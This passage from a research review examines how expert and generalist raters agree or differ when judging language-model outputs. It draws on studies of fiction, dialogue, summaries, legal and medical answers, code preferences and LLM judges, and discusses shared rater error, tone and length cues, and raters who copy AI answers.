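The clearest difference between the average views of experts and generalists comes from fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions. The researchers then trained separate versions of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of these authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI excerpts blind, and no writer judged their own work.

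| Question | AI model | Writers who chose the AI excerpt | General readers who chose the AI excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Which is better written? | Trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Trained on the author's books | 74% | 80% |

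The paper reports the "instructions only" results as odds ratios, which look more extreme than the choices behind them. For writing quality, the writers' ratio of 0.13 corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, not to the nearly eightfold preference for human work that it suggests. The ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one. Because every choice counts in both odds, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds.

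General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality: their kappa was 0.08, against 0.41 for the writers. They chose the AI excerpts 57% of the time, compared with 27% for the writers. Random choices could have moved the general readers' figure towards 50% but not past it, and with this many readers the excess over 50% is well beyond sampling error. As a group, the general readers therefore had a weak preference for the excerpts that the writers tended to reject.

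The writers may not represent expert readers in general. They came from similar programmes and were judging one another's work, so they may have shared ideas about good prose that other critics would reject. They weren't simply loyal to human writing, though, because they preferred the AI excerpts once the model had been trained on the author's books.

That training narrowed the gap on quality from 30 points to 12. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' view, the writers changed their minds because the excerpts no longer had recognisable AI habits such as clichés. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions alone and 3% of those from the trained models. Before the training, the writers were much less likely to choose excerpts that the detector flagged, while general readers were far less sensitive to the features it detected. These models all date from 2024, so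 the gap could well be different for current ones.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with 131 lay readers and uses majority votes instead of individual choices. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers in 44.0%, a gap of nearly 39 points. Using majority votes widened the gap because it left out the experts who dissented. After the training, the gap was 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant. Results from the larger group of readers show that a real difference remained, so the smaller analysis probably had too little data to detect it.

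### Close agreement on casual conversation

In an older study, crowdworkers and experts agreed far more closely. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of replies from versions of BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot. On 200 comparisons, the majority label of five crowdworkers matched the experts' label 86% of the time, with ties included. The two groups picked opposite winners 6.5% of the time. The full table of results implies a kappa of 0.79.

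Several features of the study raise this figure. The experts were the researchers, who also wrote the crowdworkers' instructions, so the two groups probably had the same idea of a good reply. In the instructions, the researchers defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, and told raters to record a tie unless one reply was much better. They also mixed in questions with obvious answers and discarded the work of people who failed too many. Taking the majority of five crowdworkers probably reduced noise. The software recorded a tie automatically when two replies were identical, which may have added some guaranteed matches.

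Even so, the result shows that crowdworkers can reproduce expert labels when the instructions are clear and the task needs no special knowledge. Someone who has never studied conversation can tell that a reply about onions doesn't belong in a chat about dogs.

*Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022) also found close agreement between experts and non-experts, though it did not study language model outputs. Language learners and professionals such as teachers and examiners ranked phrases by difficulty, and the two groups' rankings correlated strongly. The learners were non-experts only in the formal sense that they had no professional training, since they knew from experience which phrases are hard to learn.

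### Which pool do LLM judges agree with?

A developer who tests an LLM judge against human labels may get a different result depending on who provided them. Jha tested three open-weight models on 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, showing every pair in both orders. Where a judge gave the same answer in both orders, its label matched the crowd's majority label more often than the experts':

| Judge | Matched the experts | Matched the crowd | Difference |
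|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

These data show a small lean. When Jha counted all the sampled comparisons, including those where a judge changed its answer, the differences fell to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many items also showed no clear difference.

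Response order and answer format affected the judges more than the choice of pool did. The judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items when the two responses swapped places. Changing only one judge's answer format left just 47.2% of its labels the same.

Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowd preferences from their training data, but could not test this. The crowd's labels may also be slightly less noisy than the experts'. A judge that favors neither pool will match the more consistent one more often, and the crowdworkers may have agreed with one another up to 5 points more often than the experts did. Jha considered a related explanation, that noise in the judges produces the effect, but withdrew it because the most consistent judge had the smallest lean. That finding doesn't rule out a difference in noise between the pools.

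On other tasks, LLM judges agree more with experts than with generalists. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, two judges' agreement with the average rating was 0.63 to 0.72 for counsellors and 0.30 to 0.42 for lay raters. In the conversations Kumar and colleagues studied, the median kappa was 0.60 between the judge and the experts and 0.30 between the judge and the crowd. In both studies, the experts' combined ratings were probably less noisy than the generalists', which accounts for some of the difference.

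The pattern also appears in ratings of text summaries. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two LLM judges agreed far more with experts than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied, so the crowdworkers may not have been distinguishing between the criteria. On fluency, however, both the judges and the crowdworkers tended to disagree with the experts.

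*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, taken from 14 papers in which people had classified texts. Agreement with the original human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.329 for language models and 0.199 for crowdworkers, and the models agreed more closely than the crowdworkers in 11 of the 14 papers. Both averages are low partly because the sample included extra texts that people had found hard to classify. The original coders knew each paper's classification scheme but were not necessarily experts in the subject.

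Most of these tasks have written criteria, which a model can apply consistently and a hurried crowdworker may skim. MultiPref's overall preference leaves more to the rater's judgment. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Pang and colleagues also asked for an overall preference, and their judge, GPT-3.5, matched the experts on 64.5% of comparisons and the crowdworkers on 54.5%. So judges don't generally agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, but their measured accuracy depends on the pool of raters. Jha's advice to name the pool whenever reporting a judge's agreement with people applies whichever group the judge agrees with more.

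### Which tasks have a large gap?

These studies differ in their raters, questions and label scales, so comparing them can suggest which features matter but can't isolate the effect of any one. The best evidence comes from fiction, where the same people answered the same questions about two kinds of AI writing. The gap between writers and general readers was much larger when the AI excerpts had flaws that the writers noticed and the general readers didn't mind. The size of the gap therefore depends on the responses as well as the raters, so a figure for one model may not hold for another.

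Experts and the crowd can differ widely even on questions where experts agree with one another. In Kumar and colleagues' data, experts agreed well on whether a response contained practical advice (median kappa 0.77), but the crowd agreed with them much less (kappa 0.34). Across all 21 questions, experts' agreement with one another correlated only weakly with their agreement with the crowd (0.17), but much more strongly with their agreement with the language model (0.67). Recognizing practical advice doesn't require a qualification, so the crowd's disagreement with experts on that question is more likely due to inattention than ignorance.

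Training didn't reliably close the gap between crowdworkers and experts. The crowdworkers who rated one set of conversations had received an hour of training. Their kappa with the experts was 0.70 on whether a response expressed warmth or concern, higher than the kappa between any two experts. On whether a response explored the other person's feelings, their kappa with the experts was 0.51, compared with at least 0.74 between experts.

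Generalists with first-hand experience of what they are judging seem to come closer to experts than the label "generalist" suggests. Language learners ranked difficult phrases much as their teachers did, and survivors of abuse recognised the danger of retaliation. That experience would not have helped the survivors judge whether spyware can remain after a factory reset.

These studies provide little evidence about medicine or code, the fields where a missed error could do the most harm. Emotional support is the closest to medicine, and its results come from two counsellors and 60 responses. The medical experts and students in Vanbelle and Albert's study judged diagnostic questions instead of model outputs, and medical students are hardly generalists. HelpSteer3-Preference includes code, but no generalists labelled it. A direct test would give experts and generalists code that reads well but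 fails when run, so the correct label would not depend on either group's opinion.

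## Why can generalists agree with one another and still differ from experts?

Generalists may agree with one another because they make the same mistakes, or because they want the same things and experts want something else. Their labels can look identical in both cases. As an example of a shared mistake, generalists may all approve code that reads well but fails when run.

### A model of shared error

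Suppose generalists compare 100 pairs of programs, and one program in each pair is better. On 80 easy pairs, the worse program is obviously broken, and each generalist picks the better one 95% of the time. On the other 20 pairs, the worse program is tidy and well explained but doesn't work, and each generalist picks the worse one 90% of the time. They work alone and can't record ties.

Each generalist is right on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 78% of pairs. Two generalists agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the easy pairs and 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the hard ones, or 89% overall. Someone who assumed that every rater was equally accurate on every pair and made independent errors would infer from this agreement that each was right 94% of the time.

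A majority vote hardly helps:

| Generalists voting | Right on easy pairs | Right on hard pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.9% | 80% |
| 25 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Extra raters correct the occasional slips on easy pairs, but they also outvote the few people who were right about the hard ones.

According to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and voters decide independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, the group's accuracy approaches zero instead. The generalists in the example decide independently. Although their average accuracy is 78%, they are usually wrong about the hard pairs, so a larger group of them would be even less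 likely to judge those pairs correctly.

*JudgmentBench*, a legal benchmark (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives similar conditions for combining comparisons. People must favour the better output on average for every pair, not just across all pairs, and their judgements must be independent enough for a sample to reveal that average.

Experts who are right 95% of the time on every pair would agree with one another on 90.5% of pairs but with the generalists on only 75%. If the better program appears equally often on each side, kappa is 0.81 within the experts, 0.78 within the generalists and 0.50 between them, so normalised cross-kappa is 0.64. The figures would be the same if the generalists knew that the tidy programs didn't work and preferred them anyway, perhaps because they wanted something to learn from, so no agreement statistic can distinguish that case from one in which the generalists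 were mistaken.

### Tone, length and other visible cues

Raters who don't know which response is right may guess, which adds noise that a majority vote can reduce. They tend to make the same mistakes only when something biases their guesses in the same direction, usually a feature everyone can see, such as length, formatting or a confident tone.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of confidence by instructing five models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles. One instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, and another told it to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers didn't see the instructions. One group marked errors in the responses, a second scored overall quality and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers also checked some of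 the responses for errors.

| Style | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In assertive responses, crowdworkers reported factual errors about a tenth as often as the researchers did, compared with more than half as often in cautious responses. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers' percentages correspond to only 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own checks aren't strictly unbiased.

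Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern well. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated it below the response it appeared with over 97% of the time, so they were evidently reading. But they also marked these misplaced responses as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression, which then affects how they rate specific qualities such as factuality.

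Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This correlation alone doesn't show that tone misled raters, because better responses may tend to sound more confident. The error reports are better evidence because raters were asked whether a response was factually incorrect, and their answer shouldn't depend on whether they like confident prose.

Those models date from 2023, and newer work shows that experts respond to visible cues too. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys compared them. The better answer was nearly always longer. To separate length from quality, the researchers reversed the difference in length. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, they generated a new weaker answer of about 1,400 words. Twelve of the original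 attorneys then compared the new weaker answers with the same excellent ones.

The attorneys chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards, a drop of about 27 points (95% interval 11 to 41). Length alone may not explain most of the drop, because a model that writes 800 more words about a contract may add useful analysis, and nobody independently checked whether the longer answers were still worse. In the original comparisons, a bigger difference in length also didn't make the attorneys more likely to choose the longer answer.

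In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose an answer and also scored both answers on several criteria. In 46.0% of cases, the chosen answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, though it scored lower in only 4.0%. In the other 42%, the clinician gave both answers the same harmlessness score, so the choice had to depend on something other than harmlessness.

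The researchers also found that "surface" features predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than the clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.588 compared with 0.551). But the surface features included clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length, and completeness can be a matter of substance, as when an answer leaves out when to call an ambulance. The study is therefore weak evidence that appearance misled the clinicians, though it does give good reason to ask about safety separately.

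Cues can be as small as a phrase. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that human raters favour responses containing "rather than" more consistently than LLM judges do. The effect on any one comparison is modest, and the analysis controls only for length, so responses with the phrase may have been better in other ways.

### Claims that raters can't check

Visible cues matter most when raters can't judge the content directly. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often people notice mistakes in long factual responses. The researchers generated two similar responses to each prompt and introduced errors into one by changing one to three names, numbers or dates. Three people then compared each pair. On average, they recorded a tie on 18% of pairs and chose the unaltered response in about 77% of the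 rest.

That means they preferred the response with the planted errors in about 19% of all comparisons. If everyone who missed the errors guessed, and half of those guesses were right, the errors decided only about 54% of the choices that weren't ties. The two responses had a similar style, so little would have biased the guesses toward either one. On real data, the response with the invented statistic might also look better researched, and then the same lack of knowledge would lead raters to make the same wrong choice.

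Time is another limit. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 for each pair of responses. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and two responses, check each response for seven kinds of error and look up any doubtful facts. The study didn't vary the time allowed, so we can't tell from it how many of the missed errors came from haste and how many from ignorance. An hour would be enough time to look up a date, but probably not to learn enough pharmacology to question a drug dose.

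Language models share gaps in knowledge too. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judging long research reports, describes two reports on Chinese films. Both gave one film's takings as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A yi is 100 million, so the correct figure is about $2.1 billion. Two LLM judges from different companies read yi as "billion", got more than $20 billion and dismissed the figure as fabricated in the better report, but didn't object to it in the other. The judges agreed only because neither knew the film's record and both misread the unit.

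### Working conditions

Raters might also share preferences because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material changes what raters reward. They guess that strained raters come to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and to dislike responses that move quickly to advice.

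If strain affects the raters behind 20% of labels and makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, the average preference for that response rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

Shared conditions also make a large sample less informative than it looks. Survey statisticians divide the number of people by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the sample is about as informative as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes a developer's estimate of the average preference less precise, but the 3-point shift would remain even if the raters were independent.

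These values are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on preference raters yet, and most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content. Only a company with individual work histories can check this. Labels that stay stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

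Their other four predictions are about finished models, for example that the validating style will be strongest when users are distressed or lonely. These are much weaker tests, because a company may have designed its model to behave that way. A simpler experiment would be to show raters the same comparisons at random points in a shift. If their choices changed between the first hour and the sixth, working conditions would be affecting the labels, and that result wouldn't depend on any theory about validation. Even then, the effect would help explain why generalists differ from experts only if the two groups worked under different conditions or reacted to them differently.

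### How a project can create agreement

Sometimes raters agree because the project removed the disagreement. HelpSteer2, for instance, filtered out both disputed samples and raters who often disagreed with the rest.

Deleting disputed items removes random error much more effectively than shared error. Suppose two generalists label the 100 pairs of programs, and the developer drops every pair they disagree on. About 89 pairs remain and agreement rises to 100%, but only 81.5% of the remaining labels are correct. Nearly all the remaining mistakes are on the hard pairs, where both generalists chose the tidy program that doesn't work.

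Removing raters who disagree with the group can make the ratings less accurate. Suppose one of the generalists is an experienced programmer who has a 95% chance of judging each pair correctly. This person would agree with each of the others on 75% of pairs, while the others would agree with one another on 89%. A rule that removes anyone below 80% would therefore remove the most accurate rater in the pool. There is no evidence that this happened in HelpSteer2, and many raters who disagree with everyone are careless. But a developer can't tell from a low agreement rate alone whether a rater is careless or more accurate than the group. Test items with known answers, including some hard ones, would be a safer basis for deciding whom to remove.

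A project can also select raters who agree with the researchers, as OpenAI did for its early work on summaries. This makes sense if the researchers know what a good summary is, but high agreement between raters and researchers is then partly a result of the selection. Selection doesn't always make raters agree more with one another. In the InstructGPT study, the unscreened contractors agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did.

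Raters can also reach agreement by discussing their differences. For DeepResearch RewardBench, three people who had doctorates or were studying for them ranked the reports for each task independently, then discussed any differences. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. Liu and colleagues discarded tasks on which the three still disagreed, reasoning that different reports might have different strengths and no clear winner. This is a sensible way to build a test with clear answers, but it leaves out the comparisons on which reasonable people differ.

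Discussion can make the labels better or worse, depending on how the raters settle their differences. When three generalists judge one of the hard pairs of programs, at least one of them has a 27% chance of picking the better program. If that person can run the code and show that the tidy program fails, discussion could raise the group's accuracy on hard pairs from 10% to 27%. If the group just follows its majority, accuracy falls to about 3%. The agreement rate after discussion would be 100% in both cases.

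The labels in DeepResearch RewardBench also began as scores from two language models, and the researchers removed items on which the human assessment "diverged completely" from those scores. The remaining human judgements therefore agree with the models' scores partly because of this filtering. Liu and colleagues did guard against one shared error by comparing only reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other, so neither people nor models could do well on the benchmark just by choosing the longer report.

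### Raters who use AI

Two raters who ask the same chatbot which response is better are not giving independent opinions. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that companies working for OpenAI had fired several contractors for using AI in their work (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). The report drew on internal documents and interviews with contractors. One said that people lose their jobs for using AI "all the time". Another admitted to using it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter.

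Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches. According to an internal document, some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, but 404 Media does not estimate how many use AI, and its interviewees describe only people who were caught.

Agreement figures are a poor way to detect raters who copy their answers from an automated judge. In GDPval, human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time and with an automated judge 66% of the time. Suppose 30% of raters secretly copied that judge's answers. Two copiers would always agree (9% of pairs), a copier and an honest rater would agree 66% of the time (42% of pairs), and two honest raters would agree 71% of the time (49% of pairs). Overall agreement would be 71.5%, almost the same as if everyone were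 honest, even though 30% of the labels would contain all of the judge's biases.

According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. The first two can reveal AI use in a written explanation, but not in a choice between A and B. Comparing a rater's choices with those of popular chatbots might help. An honest rater should match a chatbot about as often as other people do, and someone who matches it 95% of the time is probably using it.

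A fourth contractor, who has trained models for several companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Ordinary quality checks catch this more easily than they catch copying from a competent chatbot, because random choices lower a rater's agreement with everyone else, and consistently choosing the worst response lowers it even further.

### Telling shared error from a difference in values

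If generalists and experts choose opposite responses, the developer needs to know whether the generalists would still make the same choice after learning what the experts know.

| Test | Expected if generalists share an error | Expected if they value something else |
|---|---|---|
| Point out a verified mistake in the response they chose | Many change their choice | Most keep it |
| Give them more time and reference material | They move closer to the experts | The gap remains |
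| Change the tone but none of the claims | Their answers to factual questions change | Only their overall preferences change |
| Use pairs in which neither response contains a mistake | The gap mostly disappears | The gap remains |
| Compare their labels with what they ask for as users | Little connection | Labels match their requests |

The most direct test is to point out a mistake to raters and see whether they change their choice. This needs a control because some raters may defer to any confident explanation, as some MT-Bench raters may have done after seeing GPT-4's reasoning. A developer could show some raters a true note about the mistake and others an equally confident but misleading note in favour of the response they rejected, then tell everyone the truth. If 60% change their choice after the true note and 15% after the misleading one, the true information probably explains most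 of the changes. If 60% change their choice after either note, the experiment shows only how easily raters defer.

Some of the remaining 40% may have understood the mistake and decided that it didn't matter. A traveller might prefer a lively itinerary with the wrong opening date for a museum and check the date later. That preference is legitimate, but it would be harder to defend if the error were a wrong drug dose, where the rater may be choosing on behalf of someone who can't spot the mistake.

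The requests people make as users are a useful check on their ratings because they don't depend on the rating form. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared participants' ratings with the requests they made in their other conversations. People who asked for shorter responses more often than longer ones gave length less weight when rating. This suggests that at least part of the preference for longer responses reflects real taste. At least 24% of participants had asked for a longer or more detailed response, compared with 7% who had asked for a shorter one.

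Asking people what they value seems to work less well. In the same study, participants' stated priorities had no detectable connection with the weight they gave to length. If most generalists say they care about brevity but then choose long-winded outputs, a developer who treats those choices as errors could be blaming the raters' judgement for a flaw in the questionnaire.

These tests work best when there is a fact to discover. The general readers who preferred AI-written fiction had not made a factual error that a novelist could correct. But some of them may have enjoyed a phrase because they had never seen it before. If they grew tired of it after reading twenty more AI stories that used it, their first choice would seem to reflect limited experience more than settled taste. A developer could test this by having people rate the same story before and after reading the others, while a second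 group reads twenty unrelated stories to account for ordinary boredom.

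## Do experts agree with one another, and whose judgement should count?

Developers who suspect that generalists are all making the same mistake usually ask experts for the correct label. This works only if experts give similar labels, but in the studies that measured expert agreement, they often didn't.

### Three psychiatrists

The lowest agreement comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists each score the same 360 responses from four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers wrote the users' messages, which covered conditions from ADHD to psychosis at three levels of severity. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising on other responses and discussing their differences, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

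The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI's role) to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was widest on suicide and self-harm. They measured the average distance of the psychiatrists' three scores from their mean. It was 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. In their table, however, the distance was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67, so the psychiatrists typically differed by about a point on every topic, and only somewhat more on suicide than on ADHD.

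In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and passed most that couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help. Expert C looked for cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that further training would mostly produce conformity.

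### How much of the disagreement is principled?

The boundaries scores are the best evidence for this conclusion. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, and the published averages imply that the other 28 averaged about 3.6. This pattern fits someone applying a single strict rule. Expert A's average was 3.82.

But the scoring guide may have caused part of the gap. It reserves a 2 for responses that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 for those that state their role clearly and recommend professional care. A response that recommends care without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits half of each description. Expert A and Expert C may simply have resolved this ambiguity differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer should rewrite the question if raters read it differently, and represent both views if their values differ.

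Asking the psychiatrists whether the response says that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help, could show which it is. They would probably agree on both answers, and any remaining dispute would be about whether the reminder is necessary.

Some of the study's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues interpret the Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries as one rater scoring high when the others scored low, but a constant gap between a lenient and a strict rater can also make alpha negative. If one rater gives three responses 4, 5 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3 and 2, alpha is −0.36, although they rank the responses identically. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together.

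The paper also describes Expert C as finding the responses the most harmful, with an average of 4.73 for severity of harm, but in the scoring guide a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Expert C therefore rated the responses safer than the other two experts did, while giving them the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. These ratings would fit someone who thought the responses harmless but inadequate, which is not how the paper describes Expert C.

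Explanations that people give after scoring may be rationalisations. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility about nine experts who scored business proposals and later wrote down their criteria. The researchers edited a small language model to imitate each expert. When they added the written criteria to the expert's background, the model predicted the scores less accurately for seven of the nine. The editing method may partly explain this, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts' stated criteria are the ones they used.

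The study had only three raters, each with a different outlook. Expert A had the least clinical experience, at four years, and was the only one who also treated hospital inpatients, so the effects of outlook, experience and personal habit can't be separated. No one scored a response twice. A stronger study would recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook, record the outlook before they start, and have them score some responses twice. If psychiatrists with the same outlook agreed with one another much more than with the rest, the explanation that they differ on principle would be convincing. This study supports one probable difference of principle, about disclaimers, but doesn't establish whether the other disagreements were also principled.

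### Did similar responses lower the coefficients?

The similar quality of the responses probably lowered the coefficients, as happened with Hallgren's highly trained therapists. The three psychiatrists' average scores for severity of harm were 3.94, 4.32 and 4.73 out of 5, which left little room for differences between responses. The correlation for that factor was 0.186. It would have been 0.48 if the study had included enough bad responses to double the standard deviation of real quality and the psychiatrists had disagreed by the same amount.

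The low figures are realistic for a project that rates current models, because it would face the same narrow range. The study contained few dangerous responses, so the figures don't show that psychiatrists would fail to recognise one.

The study also used scores instead of preference labels, and its correlation coefficient falls when experts differ in strictness. Expert A scored about half a point higher than Expert C overall, which lowers the coefficient but wouldn't by itself change which of two responses either expert preferred. But on boundaries, Expert C gave 92% of responses the same score, so converting that expert's scores to comparisons would produce ties on about 85% of pairs.

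### Agreement in other expert pools

Physicians agreed more often when they answered narrower questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, includes 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether a response met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two judges, and pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgements, so chance agreement is about 65% and kappa is about 0.38. The paper also quotes an agreement range of 55% to 75% from OpenAI's own analysis. This is probably macro F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, because the paper elsewhere reports macro F1 between physicians as 0.57 to 0.73.

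Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement among GDPval's professional graders, but their scoring was generous. They gave half credit when one grader recorded a tie and the other picked a winner, so two graders who chose win, tie or loss at random would score 56%. If wins and losses were equally common and ties made up no more than a third of labels, the 71% would correspond to a weighted kappa of 0.34 to 0.42. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's.

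Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports. At least three people from a pool of 16 "experts" judged each pair. These experts needed a master's degree, but not in the report's subject, so they resemble well-educated generalists, though they could skip pairs outside their expertise. They agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428.

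The researchers in that project kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choices harder and pushed the figure down. They also admitted only raters who matched the researchers' own labels on at least 80% of practice pairs, and discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth opinion, both of which pushed the figure up.

Software engineers differed widely in which code they preferred. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 engineers compared 2,944 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in a pair solved the same problem, but one might have more comments, for example, or split the work into more functions. Three engineers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Their ratings differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they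 had picked scores at random.

| Raters | What they judged | Agreement | After correction for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists | Mental health responses, on eight factors | Not reported | 0.09 to 0.30 (intraclass correlation) |
| 186 physicians | Whether a response met a criterion | 78% | About 0.38 |
| Professionals in 44 occupations | Work by models and people | 71%, with half credit for some ties | About 0.34 to 0.42 |
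| 16 people with a master's degree | Pairs of research reports | 71% | 0.43 |
| 73 software engineers | Pairs of working programs | Average gap of 1.74 points | Not reported |

Mokhova and colleagues left out an agreement coefficient because they consider the preferences subjective. But calculating one doesn't require assuming that anyone is right, and it would show how much the engineers' tastes have in common. Each engineer rated roughly 90 or 180 pairs, so an analyst could also test whether individual tastes are stable, for example by checking whether someone who prefers heavily commented code in one half of their pairs also prefers it in the other.

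### Do experts agree more when answers can be checked?

If experts disagreed mainly about taste, they should agree more where one answer is demonstrably right. The evidence for this is mixed.

Lv and colleagues' results point in the expected direction. Kappa was 0.503 for law and 0.476 for science and technology, compared with 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Raw agreement between two raters was about 75% for pairs about law and 67% for those about the arts. However, they had already removed reports with evident factual errors, so easily spotted mistakes can't account for much of the difference. Legal questions may just set clearer requirements for a good report.

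The psychiatrists showed no such pattern. Their correlation for correctness was 0.204, below the 0.295 for active listening, although the confidence intervals overlap. The engineers' average gap was smallest for readability (1.49 points), which has no agreed definition, compared with 1.67 for computational complexity, which a programmer can work out mathematically. These gaps are hard to compare because they shrink whenever raters stay near the middle of the scale, whether or not they agree.

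In HealthBench, physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgement, but value judgements and the lengths of the criterion and response together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where medicine has no settled answer, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit what nobody knows, but imagine different patients when a message omits the patient's age or medication. Expert B in the psychiatry study gave the same explanation: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Even so, this kind of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation.

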